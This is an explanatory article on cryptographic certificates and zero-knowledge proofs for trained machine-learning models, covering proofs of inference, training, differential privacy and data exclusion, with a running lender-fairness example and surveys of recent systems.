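# Cryptographic certificates for trained AI models: what they can prove and what they promise about behaviour

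## What is a cryptographic certificate of a trained model?

A cryptographic certificate of a trained model is a computer-checkable proof of one precise statement about the model, its training data or its outputs. The provider, the company that trains and runs the model, produces the proof. Whoever checks it learns that the statement is true without seeing the model. The underlying mathematics dates from the 1980s, but its use in machine learning is recent. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) picked out 27 representative studies from 2017 to 2025. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model wrote a given reply, after testing it on a language model with 400 billion parameters. The motive, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models*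 (2026), is that nobody can reliably tell from the text alone which model wrote it.

A lender might use a model to approve or refuse loans under a rule that its approval rates for two groups of applicants may differ by no more than five percentage points. The lender will not hand over the model, because rivals could copy it, or the training records, because they contain real people's incomes and debts. The auditor who enforces the rule has no reason to take the lender's word. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with an insurer whose model decides claims. A certificate lets the lender prove that it meets the rule without revealing the model or the records. The auditor checks the proof, and the applicants (the users of the model) rely on the result.

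The model is a function. It takes an input x, here an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and returns an output y = f(θ, x), here "approve" or "refuse". The weights θ are the numbers that determine what the function does, and a small credit model may have a few thousand of them. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on a dataset D of past applicants whose repayment the lender knows. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the records, but a computer can derive every random choice from one starting number, the seed s. That makes training a function too, θ = Train(D, s), which somebody could in principle rerun.

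### Fixing hidden data in place

Proving something about hidden weights is pointless if the lender can swap them afterwards, so the lender must first commit to specific weights. The basic tool for this is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, say 256 bits. Changing one digit in the file changes the string beyond recognition. There are far more files than strings, so many files must share each string, but for a good hash function nobody knows how to find two that do.

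For a large dataset, the lender arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. It hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root. To show that a particular record belongs to the dataset, the lender supplies the record and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker recomputes the path to the root. With 1,048,576 records, the tree has 20 levels, so the lender supplies only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, along with the record.

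However, a hash alone can reveal the data behind it. Someone who roughly knows an applicant's income and address could hash every plausible version of the record and look for a match. Mixing in a random number, called a salt, before hashing prevents this. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking the replies of commercial language models, computes each leaf of the tree as H(label, a, salt, v), where H is the hash function, a is the position in the tree and v is the value stored there. An outsider who doesn't know the salt can't test guesses of v against the hash.

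The salted root is an example of a commitment, a short string c = Commit(θ; r) that the lender computes from its data θ and some randomness r and then publishes. A commitment has to be binding, meaning that the lender cannot later open the same string to different data. This stops the lender from showing a fair model to the auditor and then running a different one. A commitment also has to be hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the data, so the lender can publish it without exposing its secrets.

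Not every system offers both. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system for language models whose weights are already public, and commits to them with a plain Merkle root that anyone can recompute. Each proof opens a few random fragments of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights. This is harmless for an open model, but a provider that used the same scheme for a secret model and issued a thousand proofs a day would reveal all its weights in under three weeks. FlashProve uses a hiding commitment instead. Computing it for the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 39 minutes, and it then covers roughly 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The client downloads 6.5 MB.

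### Proving a statement about data nobody else can see

Once the lender has published the commitment, it can prove things about the committed model. Cryptographers split the task into a public statement and a witness, the private data that makes the statement true. For the five-point rule, the statement consists of the commitment c, the threshold and the audit set A, a list of test applicants on whom the auditor wants the approval rates measured. The witness consists of the weights θ and the randomness r. Anyone with both the statement and the witness could check whether θ and r open c and whether the model approves the two groups in A at rates within five points of each other. The lender has to convince the auditor that it holds a witness that passes this check, without revealing the witness.

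A zero-knowledge proof does this. It must be complete (an honest lender with a compliant model can always convince the auditor), sound (a lender whose statement is false can convince the auditor with only negligible probability) and zero-knowledge (the auditor learns nothing beyond the fact that the statement is true). The statement itself can still reveal information about the model. If the lender proves that the gap is below five points but then fails to prove that it is below four, the auditor can infer that the gap is probably between four and five points.

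Soundness usually comes in a stronger form, knowledge soundness, which requires that the prover knows a witness and not merely that one exists. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, illustrate the difference with the hash function SHA-256. There are more 257-bit inputs than 256-bit hashes, so two of these inputs must share a hash, but knowing this does not give anyone such a pair. Similarly, the lender's commitment c is much shorter than the weights, so some fair model very probably fits c by accident. A proof that such a model exists would therefore be little evidence that the lender's own model is fair. The useful claim is that the lender knows a fair model that fits c, and binding ensures that the lender knows only one model that fits.

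To cover a long computation with a short proof, the lender lists every intermediate value and treats the list as points on a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most k agree at no more than k points. So if the lender falsifies a single entry, its polynomial differs from the correct one almost everywhere, and checking one random point is almost always enough for the auditor to detect the fraud. If the degree is a million and the auditor picks the point from a number system with 2^124 elements, the chance of missing the fraud is about 2^−104. The lender must commit to its polynomial before it learns the point, because otherwise it could choose a false polynomial that agrees with the correct one there.

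In most modern systems, the lender computes the "random" point itself, instead of an auditor picking it, by hashing everything it has sent so far. This is called the Fiat–Shamir transform, and it produces a file that anyone can check at any later date. But it also lets a cheat try again in private, changing a message slightly and hashing again until a favourable point comes up. Security estimates therefore multiply the error by the number of hashes an attacker could compute. Solberg gives an error of 2^−103 for Sable, so a cheat who computed 2^60 hashes would have about a one in nine trillion chance of success. Because this kind of soundness holds against attackers with limited computing power, such a proof is strictly speaking called an argument, though few people outside cryptography make the distinction.

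A proof that is short and quick to check is called succinct. FlashProve's proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) takes up 18.8 MB, and Pogorelec reports that checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, with no access to the weights. Producing a proof takes much longer. Sable needs 41 to 50 times as long to prove a computation as to carry it out. A succinct proof is not necessarily zero-knowledge. Sable's proofs, for example, hide nothing in particular. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the cryptocurrency industry often say "zero-knowledge" when they mean "succinct".

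### From a network layer to equations

Proof systems deal in equations between whole numbers, and a neural network is not written that way. It is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a fixed curve. Take a tiny layer with two inputs, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and four weights, 2 and −1 in the first row and 1 and −4 in the second:

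y₁ = 2·3 + (−1)·2 = 4

y₂ = 1·3 + (−4)·2 = −5

In the proof, the weights and the sums are part of the witness, and the lender shows that they satisfy the constraints w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ − y₁ = 0 and w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ − y₂ = 0.

The curve is harder. A common one, SiLU, sends z to z/(1 + e^−z), which no short equation in whole numbers can express, so the system publishes a table. Suppose the sums are in tenths, so 4 stands for 0.4. SiLU of 0.4 is about 0.24, which rounds to 2 tenths, and SiLU of −0.5 is about −0.19, which rounds to −2 tenths. The table then has the rows (4, 2) and (−5, −2), and one row for every other permitted sum. The lender proves that each pair of sum and output in its computation is a row in the table, so the proof involves no exponentials.

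Solberg applies this method to all 64 layers of a language model with 32 billion parameters. The weights and the inputs to each matrix product are whole numbers from −127 to 127, the sums are exact, and the values of SiLU and the exponential function come from tables. Checking the equations one at a time would take too much computation to be useful at that scale, so Solberg uses two shortcuts.

The first handles matrix products. To check that C = AB, the verifier draws random numbers r and r′, which give each row and column of C a random weighting, and the whole matrix equation collapses into a single one:

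C(r, r′) = Σₖ A(r, k) · B(k, r′)

Here A, B and C are polynomials that pass through the entries of the matrices. A procedure called sumcheck removes the sum one variable at a time. In each round, the prover sends a small polynomial and the verifier replies with a random number. At the end, the only remaining claims are about single values of the polynomials, which the verifier can check against the commitment or pass back to the previous layer. A sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds, and if the random numbers come from a system of 2^124 elements, a false claim passes with probability below 2^−119.

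The second shortcut, LogUp, checks that every pair (y, a) the prover used is in the table. It combines each pair into one number, v = y + βa, where β is random, and adds up the fractions 1/(Z − v) over all the pairs. It then computes a second sum over the table's rows, counting each row's fraction as many times as the prover used that row. If the two sums agree at a random Z, every pair almost certainly came from the table. An invented pair such as (4, 9) would add a fraction to the first sum that has no match in the second.

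Both shortcuts can fail because the arithmetic wraps round at a large prime number p, as hours wrap round at twelve. If p were 7, then 4 and −3 would be the same number, so the lender could enter −3 as its first sum, look up the wrong row of the table, and still satisfy the equation. Sable's prime is 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, and the sums in its matrix products never exceed 2^29 in size, so no two of them can collide. Solberg supplies a bound of this sort for every equation in the system. In LogUp, p copies of the same invented pair would add up to p/(Z − v), which is zero in this arithmetic, so the check would miss them. Sable's longest run involves about 700 billion lookups, and p is only about two billion, so Sable splits the lookups into batches of at most 2^30.

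The proof covers the whole-number version of the model. The original uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently depending on the hardware and the order of operations, and the two versions do not always agree. On a standard text collection, Sable's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. If a lender proves its rule for the whole-number version but serves the original, the proof is, strictly speaking, about a different model. The two versions may well differ very little for a small credit model, but someone has to measure the difference.

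### Four kinds of statement

A certificate can include almost any statement that can be written as equations over committed data. Peng and colleagues sort the field into proofs of training, of testing and of inference (running the finished model on an input). Statements about the data alone are a fourth kind. In the formulas below, d is the lender's commitment to its training records D, L is a list of people who asked the lender not to use their records, and gap(θ, A) is the difference between the two groups' approval rates on the audit set A. If the model approves 124 of 200 applicants in one group and 116 of 200 in the other, the gap is 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04, and the lender passes.

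| Statement about | What the lender proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The data | d = Commit(D; r′), and D contains no record of anyone in L | Whether the records are true, and whether the lender trained on D at all |
| The training procedure | d = Commit(D; r′), c = Commit(θ; r), and θ = Train(D, s) | Whether D was an honest choice, and how the model behaves |
| The finished weights | c = Commit(θ; r), and gap(θ, A) ≤ 0.05 | How the model treats applicants who are not in A |
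| One output | c = Commit(θ; r), and y = f(θ, x) | Whether the decision is right, and what the next applicant gets |

A data statement is only as reliable as the source of the data. Allen and colleagues give the example of a system that can prove it fetched a weather report from a particular website, but cannot prove that it is raining. Similarly, the lender's certificate shows what is in D, but the proof would still be valid if half the incomes in D were invented.

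*ZKBoost* (2026) is the closest fit to the lender example for proofs about the training procedure. It covers XGBoost, a popular way of combining many small decision trees. A prover who passes its check must know both a dataset and a model that XGBoost derives from that dataset. The proof has to account for every step of training, so it takes the most computation of the four to produce. It also starts from whatever dataset the lender committed to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks in which the provider forges that dataset, and relies on outside authentication or trusted sources to rule them out.

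Names can mislead, so it helps to check the formula. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has "proof of training" in its title, but in the terms of the table it proves a statement about finished weights. The public statement consists of a model's architecture, an objective, some evaluation texts, a commitment to the weights and a claimed value. The witness consists of the weights and the intermediate results of running the model, plus an earlier version of the model if the statement compares two versions. Neither part includes the training data or the training steps.

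Statements about one output need careful wording, though they look the simplest. For a language model, y is a whole reply, and Solberg includes in the statement the rule for when the reply may stop. Without that rule, every opening portion of a correct reply would also count as correct, and a provider could save money by cutting replies short and still attach a valid proof. The client also contributes a random number that determines the random choices the model makes while writing. Song puts the provider's hidden instructions and the model's hidden reasoning into the witness, and lists what the proof still doesn't guarantee, including the truth of anything the model reads from external tools.

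The commitments link the four kinds of proof. If the same d appears in the first two proofs and the same c in the last three, an applicant can follow a chain from the records to the decision she received. The chain is broken if any of the proofs is missing. Balan and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025 and knew of no complete chain, as most research had focused on single links.

### Declarations, scores and opinions

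A lender has cheaper ways to vouch for its model, such as signing a declaration that the model meets the five-point rule. A digital signature shows that the declaration came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has altered it since. That can help in court if the declaration turns out to be a lie, but it doesn't show that the declaration is true. Song dismisses signed receipts for model outputs as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Trusted hardware, a processor that signs a report of which code it ran, improves on this because people have to trust the chip's maker instead of the lender.

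If the lender instead published only a test score, such as "94% accurate", readers could not tell which weights produced it, which cases were tested, or whether anyone ran the test. Peng and colleagues give inflated scores as the reason for proving test results. A certificate ties the score to a particular commitment and audit set, so the lender cannot make it up or reuse it for another model.

An auditor's opinion is a more serious alternative to a certificate. An auditor with full access can question staff, read complaints and notice that the incomes in the records look odd. She can also ask whether five points is a sensible threshold, which no proof system can do. But the lender has to open its files to her, and everyone else has to trust her competence and independence. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* distinguishes auditing from certification on this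 basis. The checker may see the training data in auditing but not in certification, where she also does not rely on the provider to follow any prescribed step.

The two can also work together. Luck and colleagues mention that the auditor may sign the lender's commitment once the lender has passed the audit. An applicant who later receives a proof about her own decision can then see that it refers to the approved model. If the lender produced a Fiat–Shamir proof for the audit, the applicant can download it and check it herself, but if the audit was a live exchange between lender and auditor, she must trust the auditor that the proof was valid.

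## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A developer can prove how it trained a small model. Working proofs exist for logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks with about ten million weights. Researchers have also proved single fine-tuning steps of language models with up to 13 billion weights. Nobody has proved a full training run of a large language model, because building the proof would take vastly longer than the training.

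In the lender's case, the statement contains commitments to the data, the seed and the weights:

d = Commit(D; r₁), e = Commit(s; r₂), c = Commit(θ; r₃), and θ = Train(D, s)

The auditor sees the three commitments and an exact description of Train, including the number of steps and the size of each adjustment to the weights. The witness consists of D, s, θ, the randomness in the commitments, and every number computed in getting from D to θ. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formally defined this kind of proof, and one of its examples is a lender accused of neglecting fairness.

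If the lender picks the seed freely, it can train the model with a thousand different seeds and certify whichever version it likes best, and the proof will still be valid. To prevent this, the auditor can contribute part of the seed after the lender has committed to the data and to its own part of the seed.

The description of Train is public, which is a drawback for the lender. Balan and colleagues note that companies often treat their training process as a trade secret, and a standard proof of training hides the data and the weights but not that process.

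### One training step as equations

Training a neural network repeats a short routine many thousands of times. The computer runs the model on a few records (the forward pass), works out how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error (the update). Take a tiny model with two weights, w = (2, −1), which receives the input x = (3, 2) and should answer t = 3:

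Forward: z = 2·3 + (−1)·2 = 4, and a = max(0, z) = 4

Backward: g = a − t = 1, h = g because z is positive, and h·x = (3, 2)

Update: w′ = w − 0.1·(3, 2) = (1.7, −1.2)

Here g is the slope of the error ½(a − t)² as the answer a changes, h is the slope as z changes, and h·x gives the slopes for the two weights. With the new weights, the model's answer changes from 4 to 2.7, closer to 3. In a network with many layers, each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, so a training step takes roughly three times as much matrix arithmetic as running the model.

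Sumcheck handles the matrix products, as it does when a provider proves a single output. The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, is more awkward because it isn't a sum or a product, and it affects both passes. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the prover commit to two extra numbers, the size of z, written |z|, and a bit b that is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Three equations then describe ReLU in both directions:

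z = |z|(2b − 1), a = |z|b, h = gb

In the example, |z| is 4 and b is 1, which gives z = 4, a = 4 and h = 1. If z were −5, b would be 0, and so would a and h. The verifier's random number r combines the three equations into one:

(z − |z|(2b − 1)) + r(a − |z|b) + r²(h − gb) = 0

If any of the three is false, the sum will almost certainly not be zero. The proof must also show that b is 0 or 1 and that |z| is not negative. Otherwise someone could cheat by entering −4 for |z| and 0 for b, which still gives z = 4 but makes the model output 0.

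Rounding is also a problem. Proof systems use fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as whole numbers at an agreed scale. If two numbers each have 16 binary digits after the point, their product has 32, and the computer has to cut it back to 16. Garg and colleagues point out that this happens after every multiplication, and a short equation can't express cutting off digits. Rounding matters more in training than in running a finished model because each training step starts from the previous step's rounded weights. If the scale is too coarse, small updates round to zero and the model stops learning.

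### From one step to a whole run

The proof has to show that each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Otherwise a lender could prove a thousand correct but unrelated steps.

The extra numbers for ReLU also let Sun and colleagues prove many training steps at once. Once the prover has committed to the values before and after each ReLU, the proof no longer has to follow the order of the computation. The prover can then stack similar matrix products from different layers and steps into one large block and run a single sumcheck over it. Stacking 1,024 products adds only about ten rounds to the sumcheck. For their 8-layer network with 10 million weights, the proof takes less than a second per step on a batch of 64 images.

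*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) instead uses recursion, in a system called Kaizen. After each training step, the prover produces a proof that the step is correct and that a valid proof exists for all the steps before it. The lender therefore doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance, and the auditor needs only the last proof. In the first version of the paper, that proof was 1.36 MB and took about a tenth of a second to check, however long the training had lasted.

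Producing the proof is slow. Kaizen's test case is VGG-11, an image-recognition network that also has about 10 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. The first version took 22 minutes to prove one step on a batch of 16 images, and *zkLLMPoT* gives the later figure as about 15 minutes. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take 1.5 million minutes, or almost three years, if the prover works through the steps one after another.

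*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) combines sumchecks with Merkle trees to prove the training of recurrent networks, which read a text one character or word at a time. For a network with 12 million weights, each training step takes 70.1 seconds to prove, so 100,000 steps would take 81 days. The final proof is only 165 kB.

| Work | What it trains | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression on 262,144 records | 70 minutes for the run, plus preparation |
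| Sun and colleagues | Network with 10 million weights | Under 1 second per step |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, with 10 million weights | About 15 minutes per step |
| Li and Fan | Recurrent network with 12 million weights | 70 seconds per step |

These times aren't directly comparable because the networks and batch sizes differ, and Sun and colleagues use a graphics processor. Their proof also grows slowly with the number of steps, while Kaizen's stays the same size.

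Logistic regression is far simpler than any of these networks, and many lenders still use it. It adds up weighted facts about an applicant and converts the total into a probability. Garg and colleagues trained such a model on a 4 GB dataset in about one second. The proof took 518 seconds, after 3,690 seconds of checks on the data and a preparatory phase that they did not time. The lender can do the preparation before it has any data, and can reuse the data checks to train another model on the same records. An earlier attempt at proving the training of a linear model ran out of memory at 2,000 records. Garg and colleagues avoided this by using the usual succinct methods only for sums and products. For rounding, they use a technique in which the prover simulates several parties computing together and the verifier inspects a random few of them.

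### Checking the result without repeating the work

A prover doesn't always have to follow the original order of training to prove θ = Train(D, s). XGBoost, for example, builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. At every branching, it tries many questions, such as whether an applicant's debts exceed a certain sum, and keeps the one with the highest gain, a measure of how much the question reduces the error. Repeating this search inside a proof takes a lot of computation, because the prover would have to sort hidden records into hidden branches.

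*ZKBoost* starts from the finished trees instead. It runs every record through every tree to get the record's score before and after each one. With those scores fixed, the prover can check all the trees in parallel, adding up the errors from the ends of the branches back to the root and showing at each branching that no other question would have had a higher gain. XGBoost also removes branches that don't help, and the shape of the remaining tree could reveal something about the data, so ZKBoost fills the gaps with dummy questions that send every record the same way.

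The proof covers a fixed-point version of XGBoost, whose accuracy stayed within 1% of the ordinary version's on three datasets, including one on credit defaults. It lacks some features of the XGBoost that companies use, including special handling of missing values, so a lender with incomplete records would have to fill the gaps before training.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proves that the finished model is close to the optimum, without proving each training step. Proving every step would make the prover's work grow in proportion to the number of steps. In logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the error has a single lowest point, where all the slopes are zero. If the slopes at θ are tiny, θ must be near that point, whatever route the training took. The choice of seed also hardly matters, because every successful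 run ends in the same place. The error of a large neural network has many low points, so small slopes are much weaker evidence that the model is near the optimum.

### Language models

The largest models in proofs of training so far are language models that someone else trained and the prover only adapts. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides proofs for LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights, the two thin matrices may have only 65,536 entries in total, 256 times fewer than the original.

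LoRA does not shrink the proof by anything close to that factor, because the error still has to travel back through the frozen layers and the proof has to cover every number produced on the way. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, Liao and colleagues needed 122 to 249 seconds to prove a step on a single example, plus 156 to 554 seconds to compute the commitments. A thousand such steps would take between three and nine days. Xia, Xu and Wang (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026) estimate that the proof alone takes about a thousand times as long as the step. Proving one step for a 7-billion-weight model uses 2.9 TB of memory in total, and it fits on one graphics processor only because the prover works through the layers one by one. Checking the proof takes less than four seconds.

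According to Xia and colleagues, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces proving time to 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four graphics processors. It also combines the steps into one certificate for the whole run. An accepted certificate rules out examples from outside an approved set, skipped or reordered updates, altered settings and breaches of agreed quotas. These guarantees hold only up to the tolerances of the fixed-point arithmetic, and they take the original model as given.

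Proving that a language model was trained from scratch in a particular way is still impractical. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that existing methods would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, a 30-day run would take about 41,000 years to prove on the same hardware. *zkLLMPoT* avoids this overhead only because the statement it proves leaves out the training steps.

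### Recording the run and replaying parts of it

Keeping a record of the training and rerunning a sample of it takes much less computation. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and records which data it used between checkpoints. The auditor picks a few stretches, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the saved weights. She needs to see the weights and the data to do this, so the developer can't keep them secret from her. The method also assumes that forging a consistent record takes at least as much computation as honest training.

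That assumption was false. Floating-point rounding varies from run to run, so an honest rerun rarely matches exactly. The auditor must therefore accept small differences, which a forger can exploit. In *Adversarial Examples for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang and colleagues showed that a thief could take a finished model, invent a series of checkpoints leading up to it, and adjust the data until each stretch passed the test, with less work than training the model. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original scheme, found forgeries that took less computation and also worked when the auditor changed her settings. They concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

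Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a more statistical method, Proof-of-Training-Data, in 2023. A language model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. The auditor can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows this effect on the data that the record lists just before it. The test assumes that the effect is hard to fake and that any cheating would disturb it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the test often missed undeclared data that a developer had added to the declared data, because the model still predicts the declared text just as well.

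Liu and Sharma's system records an entry for every training step, containing hashes of the data and of the optimiser's state (the running averages that training keeps alongside the weights), plus a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. Each entry also depends on the previous one, so the developer can't change an old one unnoticed. The system then replays a random 1% of the steps. It captures the exact program the graphics processor ran, so it can repeat a step without outside influences that could change the result.

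Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so Liu and Sharma first multiply each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow random matrix and hash the much smaller result. Some changes to the weights leave this fingerprint intact, but only if they affect many weights at once. To test the method, they searched for changes to a model with 100 million weights that would alter its behaviour on chosen texts while preserving the fingerprint. The check caught every altered model they report. For a language model with 2.02 billion weights, the system multiplied running time by at most 1.19 and memory use by at most 1.11.

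The chance that replay catches a developer depends on how many steps the developer falsifies. If k steps are false and the system replays each step with probability p, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.01, a developer that falsifies 459 steps has about a 1% chance of going undetected, but one that falsifies a single step has a 99% chance. In their experiments, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared text evenly over the run and caught nearly every attack that was large enough, by the standards of earlier research, to poison a model. A developer that knows the rules would instead concentrate its cheating in as few steps as possible, and replay alone offers little protection against that.

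A more basic weakness is that the program that makes the entries and chooses the replays runs on the developer's own computer. To prevent tampering, Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program, scrambling its code so that the developer can run it but supposedly can't extract its secret keys or imitate it. They acknowledge that this is an engineering assumption. Such techniques have a discouraging record. Liu and Sharma cite a well-known 2003 design for hiding a key inside software, which cryptographers broke in 2004. An auditor who relies on obfuscation is therefore trusting that nobody at the company can reverse-engineer the program. Liu and Sharma's formal proofs instead assume a program that produces a cryptographic proof of its own execution, which would be safer but slower.

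Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining sampling with zero-knowledge proofs, so the auditor doesn't have to see the model or trust a hidden program. The developer commits to its data, initial weights and training recipe before it starts, which also keeps the recipe secret. During training, it publishes Merkle roots of the intermediate values at each step. The auditor later picks some steps at random, and the developer proves it carried them out correctly, in the floating-point arithmetic the processors actually used. Network devices between the computers record the traffic, because otherwise the developer could publish consistent values for a run that never took place.

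Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-weight model, not counting the proofs themselves. Most of the increase comes from making the processors round identically every time, which slowed a 7-billion-weight model by 1.6 to 8.2%. Storing the weights for the last 100 steps would take 81 TB. Nobody has built the system yet, and they think a usable prototype is about three years away. Many leading models depend on reinforcement learning and on a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only some of the weights for each token, and the design does not yet cover either.

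### Differential privacy

An auditor usually cares about the training procedure because she hopes it leads to something else, such as fair decisions. A proof of training can't guarantee that, since a model trained as claimed can still be unfair or have hidden behaviour that came from the data. Differential privacy, however, is a property of the procedure itself, so this is where a proof of training comes closest to a guarantee about the finished model.

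A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set R of possible models,

Pr[Train(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(D′) ∈ R] + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers and the probability is over the random choices in training. If ε is 0.55, e^ε is about 1.73. So, apart from the tiny allowance δ, no outcome is more than 1.73 times as likely with an applicant's record as without it. This limits what anyone can learn about her record from the model, whatever questions they ask it and however clever their attack. Nobody can confirm the property by looking at the weights, because a private and a non-private procedure can both produce the same ones. Testers can attack a model to show that it leaks, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is safe.

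The usual method changes the training step in two ways. It first scales down, or clips, each record's list of slopes so that its length as a vector is at most some limit C. If C is 1, for example, the method replaces (3, 4), which has length 5, with (0.6, 0.8). It then sums the clipped lists and adds random noise in proportion to C. No single record can move the sum by more than C, and the noise is large enough to hide a shift of that size.

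A proof has to show that the lender clipped every record's contribution and added the right noise. Clipping requires the slopes for each record, so this proof takes more computation than an ordinary proof of training, which needs only the slopes for the whole batch. A lender that chose the random seed for the noise could pick one that gave very little noise, but an auditor who chose it could subtract the noise and recover the private information. To prevent both, the lender commits to one random string, the auditor replies with another, and the lender derives the noise from the two. This keeps the lender from steering the noise without revealing it to the auditor.

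In 2024, Shamsabadi and colleagues built such a system, Confidential-DPproof. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and obtained a certificate for ε = 0.55 and δ = 0.00001. The model reached 91% accuracy, and the process took about 100 hours. Xia and colleagues list a more recent system, VeriDP, which handles networks with up to 11.2 million weights and takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record on one processor core, depending on the network. At that speed, one pass through 50,000 records would take between 5 and 118 hours.

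The certificate's privacy guarantee covers individual records, though, so it holds at full strength for a person only if she contributes just one. If she contributes k records, her guarantee weakens from ε to kε, and δ grows as well. A borrower with ten past loans might easily have ten records. Her ε would then be 5.5 instead of 0.55, and some outcomes could be 245 times as likely with her data as without it, which is hardly any protection.

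The proof of training can't rule this out. It shows what the lender did with the rows in D, but not which person each row describes. The lender could prove that no customer number appears twice, but it assigned the numbers itself. A dishonest lender could also enter the same person many times with small variations. Luck and colleagues list differential privacy among the properties a provider can appear to satisfy by forging its training data, and they class Confidential-DPproof as vulnerable to this.

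One possible fix is to use signed records. For example, a credit bureau could sign one record per borrower, containing all her loans and a unique identifier. The lender would then also prove that every row in D has a valid signature and that no identifier occurs twice. This makes the proof longer, because it must include a signature check for every row. It also shifts the trust to the bureau, which must know its borrowers and never issue anyone a second record. The bureau would also need a rule for joint loans, because a woman's income may appear in her husband's record as well as her own.

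## Can a developer prove that certain data was left out of training?

A developer can easily prove that a particular record is absent from the dataset it committed to. Proving that no other data shaped the model is much harder, because it requires a proof of training that starts from random weights, and such proofs exist only for small models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how to verify that a developer had not used a given dataset as an open question.

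Suppose a past borrower has asked the lender not to train on her record x. The lender then has to prove two statements:

x is not in D, where d = Commit(D; r₁)

θ = Train(D, s), where the initial weights come only from the seed s

The first statement proves little on its own, because the lender could commit to a dataset without her record and train on another that includes it. The second statement ties the weights to the committed dataset.

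### Proving that a record is absent

To show that a record is in a Merkle tree, the lender only has to point to it. Absence is harder to show, since the record could be at any of the leaves. Sorting the leaves solves this. The lender hashes every record, puts the hashes in ascending order, and builds the tree on top of them. Take a dataset of eight records, with the hashes shortened to four digits:

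0213, 1748, 3391, 5120, 6604, 7085, 8852, 9417

If the borrower's record has the hash 5873, it would lie between 5120 and 6604. The lender gives her those two hashes and the path from each to the root. She can tell from the left and right turns along the paths that the two hashes are fourth and fifth, so hers can't be between them.

Each path needs one extra hash per level. A dataset of 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) records has a tree of 40 levels, so the two paths take at most 80 hashes, or 2.5 KB. About half that is usually enough, because the paths of two neighbours soon merge.

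The proof only works if the tree is sorted. Otherwise the lender could put 5873 between 8852 and 9417, and 5120 and 6604 would still be neighbours. The lender therefore has to prove that every hash is larger than the one before, which takes about 1.1 trillion comparisons for the large dataset. It only has to do this once and can then answer any number of queries.

This simple version also reveals the hashes of two other borrowers, and an outsider could test guesses against them. Salts don't help here, because the borrower couldn't work out where her record belongs without knowing its salt. Instead, the lender can keep the whole tree hidden and prove in zero knowledge that it knows two neighbouring leaves, one on either side of her hash. The answers are still sensitive, because if the lender can't produce a proof for someone, that person is probably in its records. The lender should therefore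 accept queries only from the person concerned or an auditor.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses a different structure, the zero-knowledge sets of Micali, Rabin and Kilian. The bits of a record's hash give the path to its place in a tree with 2^128 places, left for each 0 and right for each 1. Nearly all the places are empty, and the owner of the set fills in an empty branch only when someone asks about it. Checking a record takes 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds, however large the set is.

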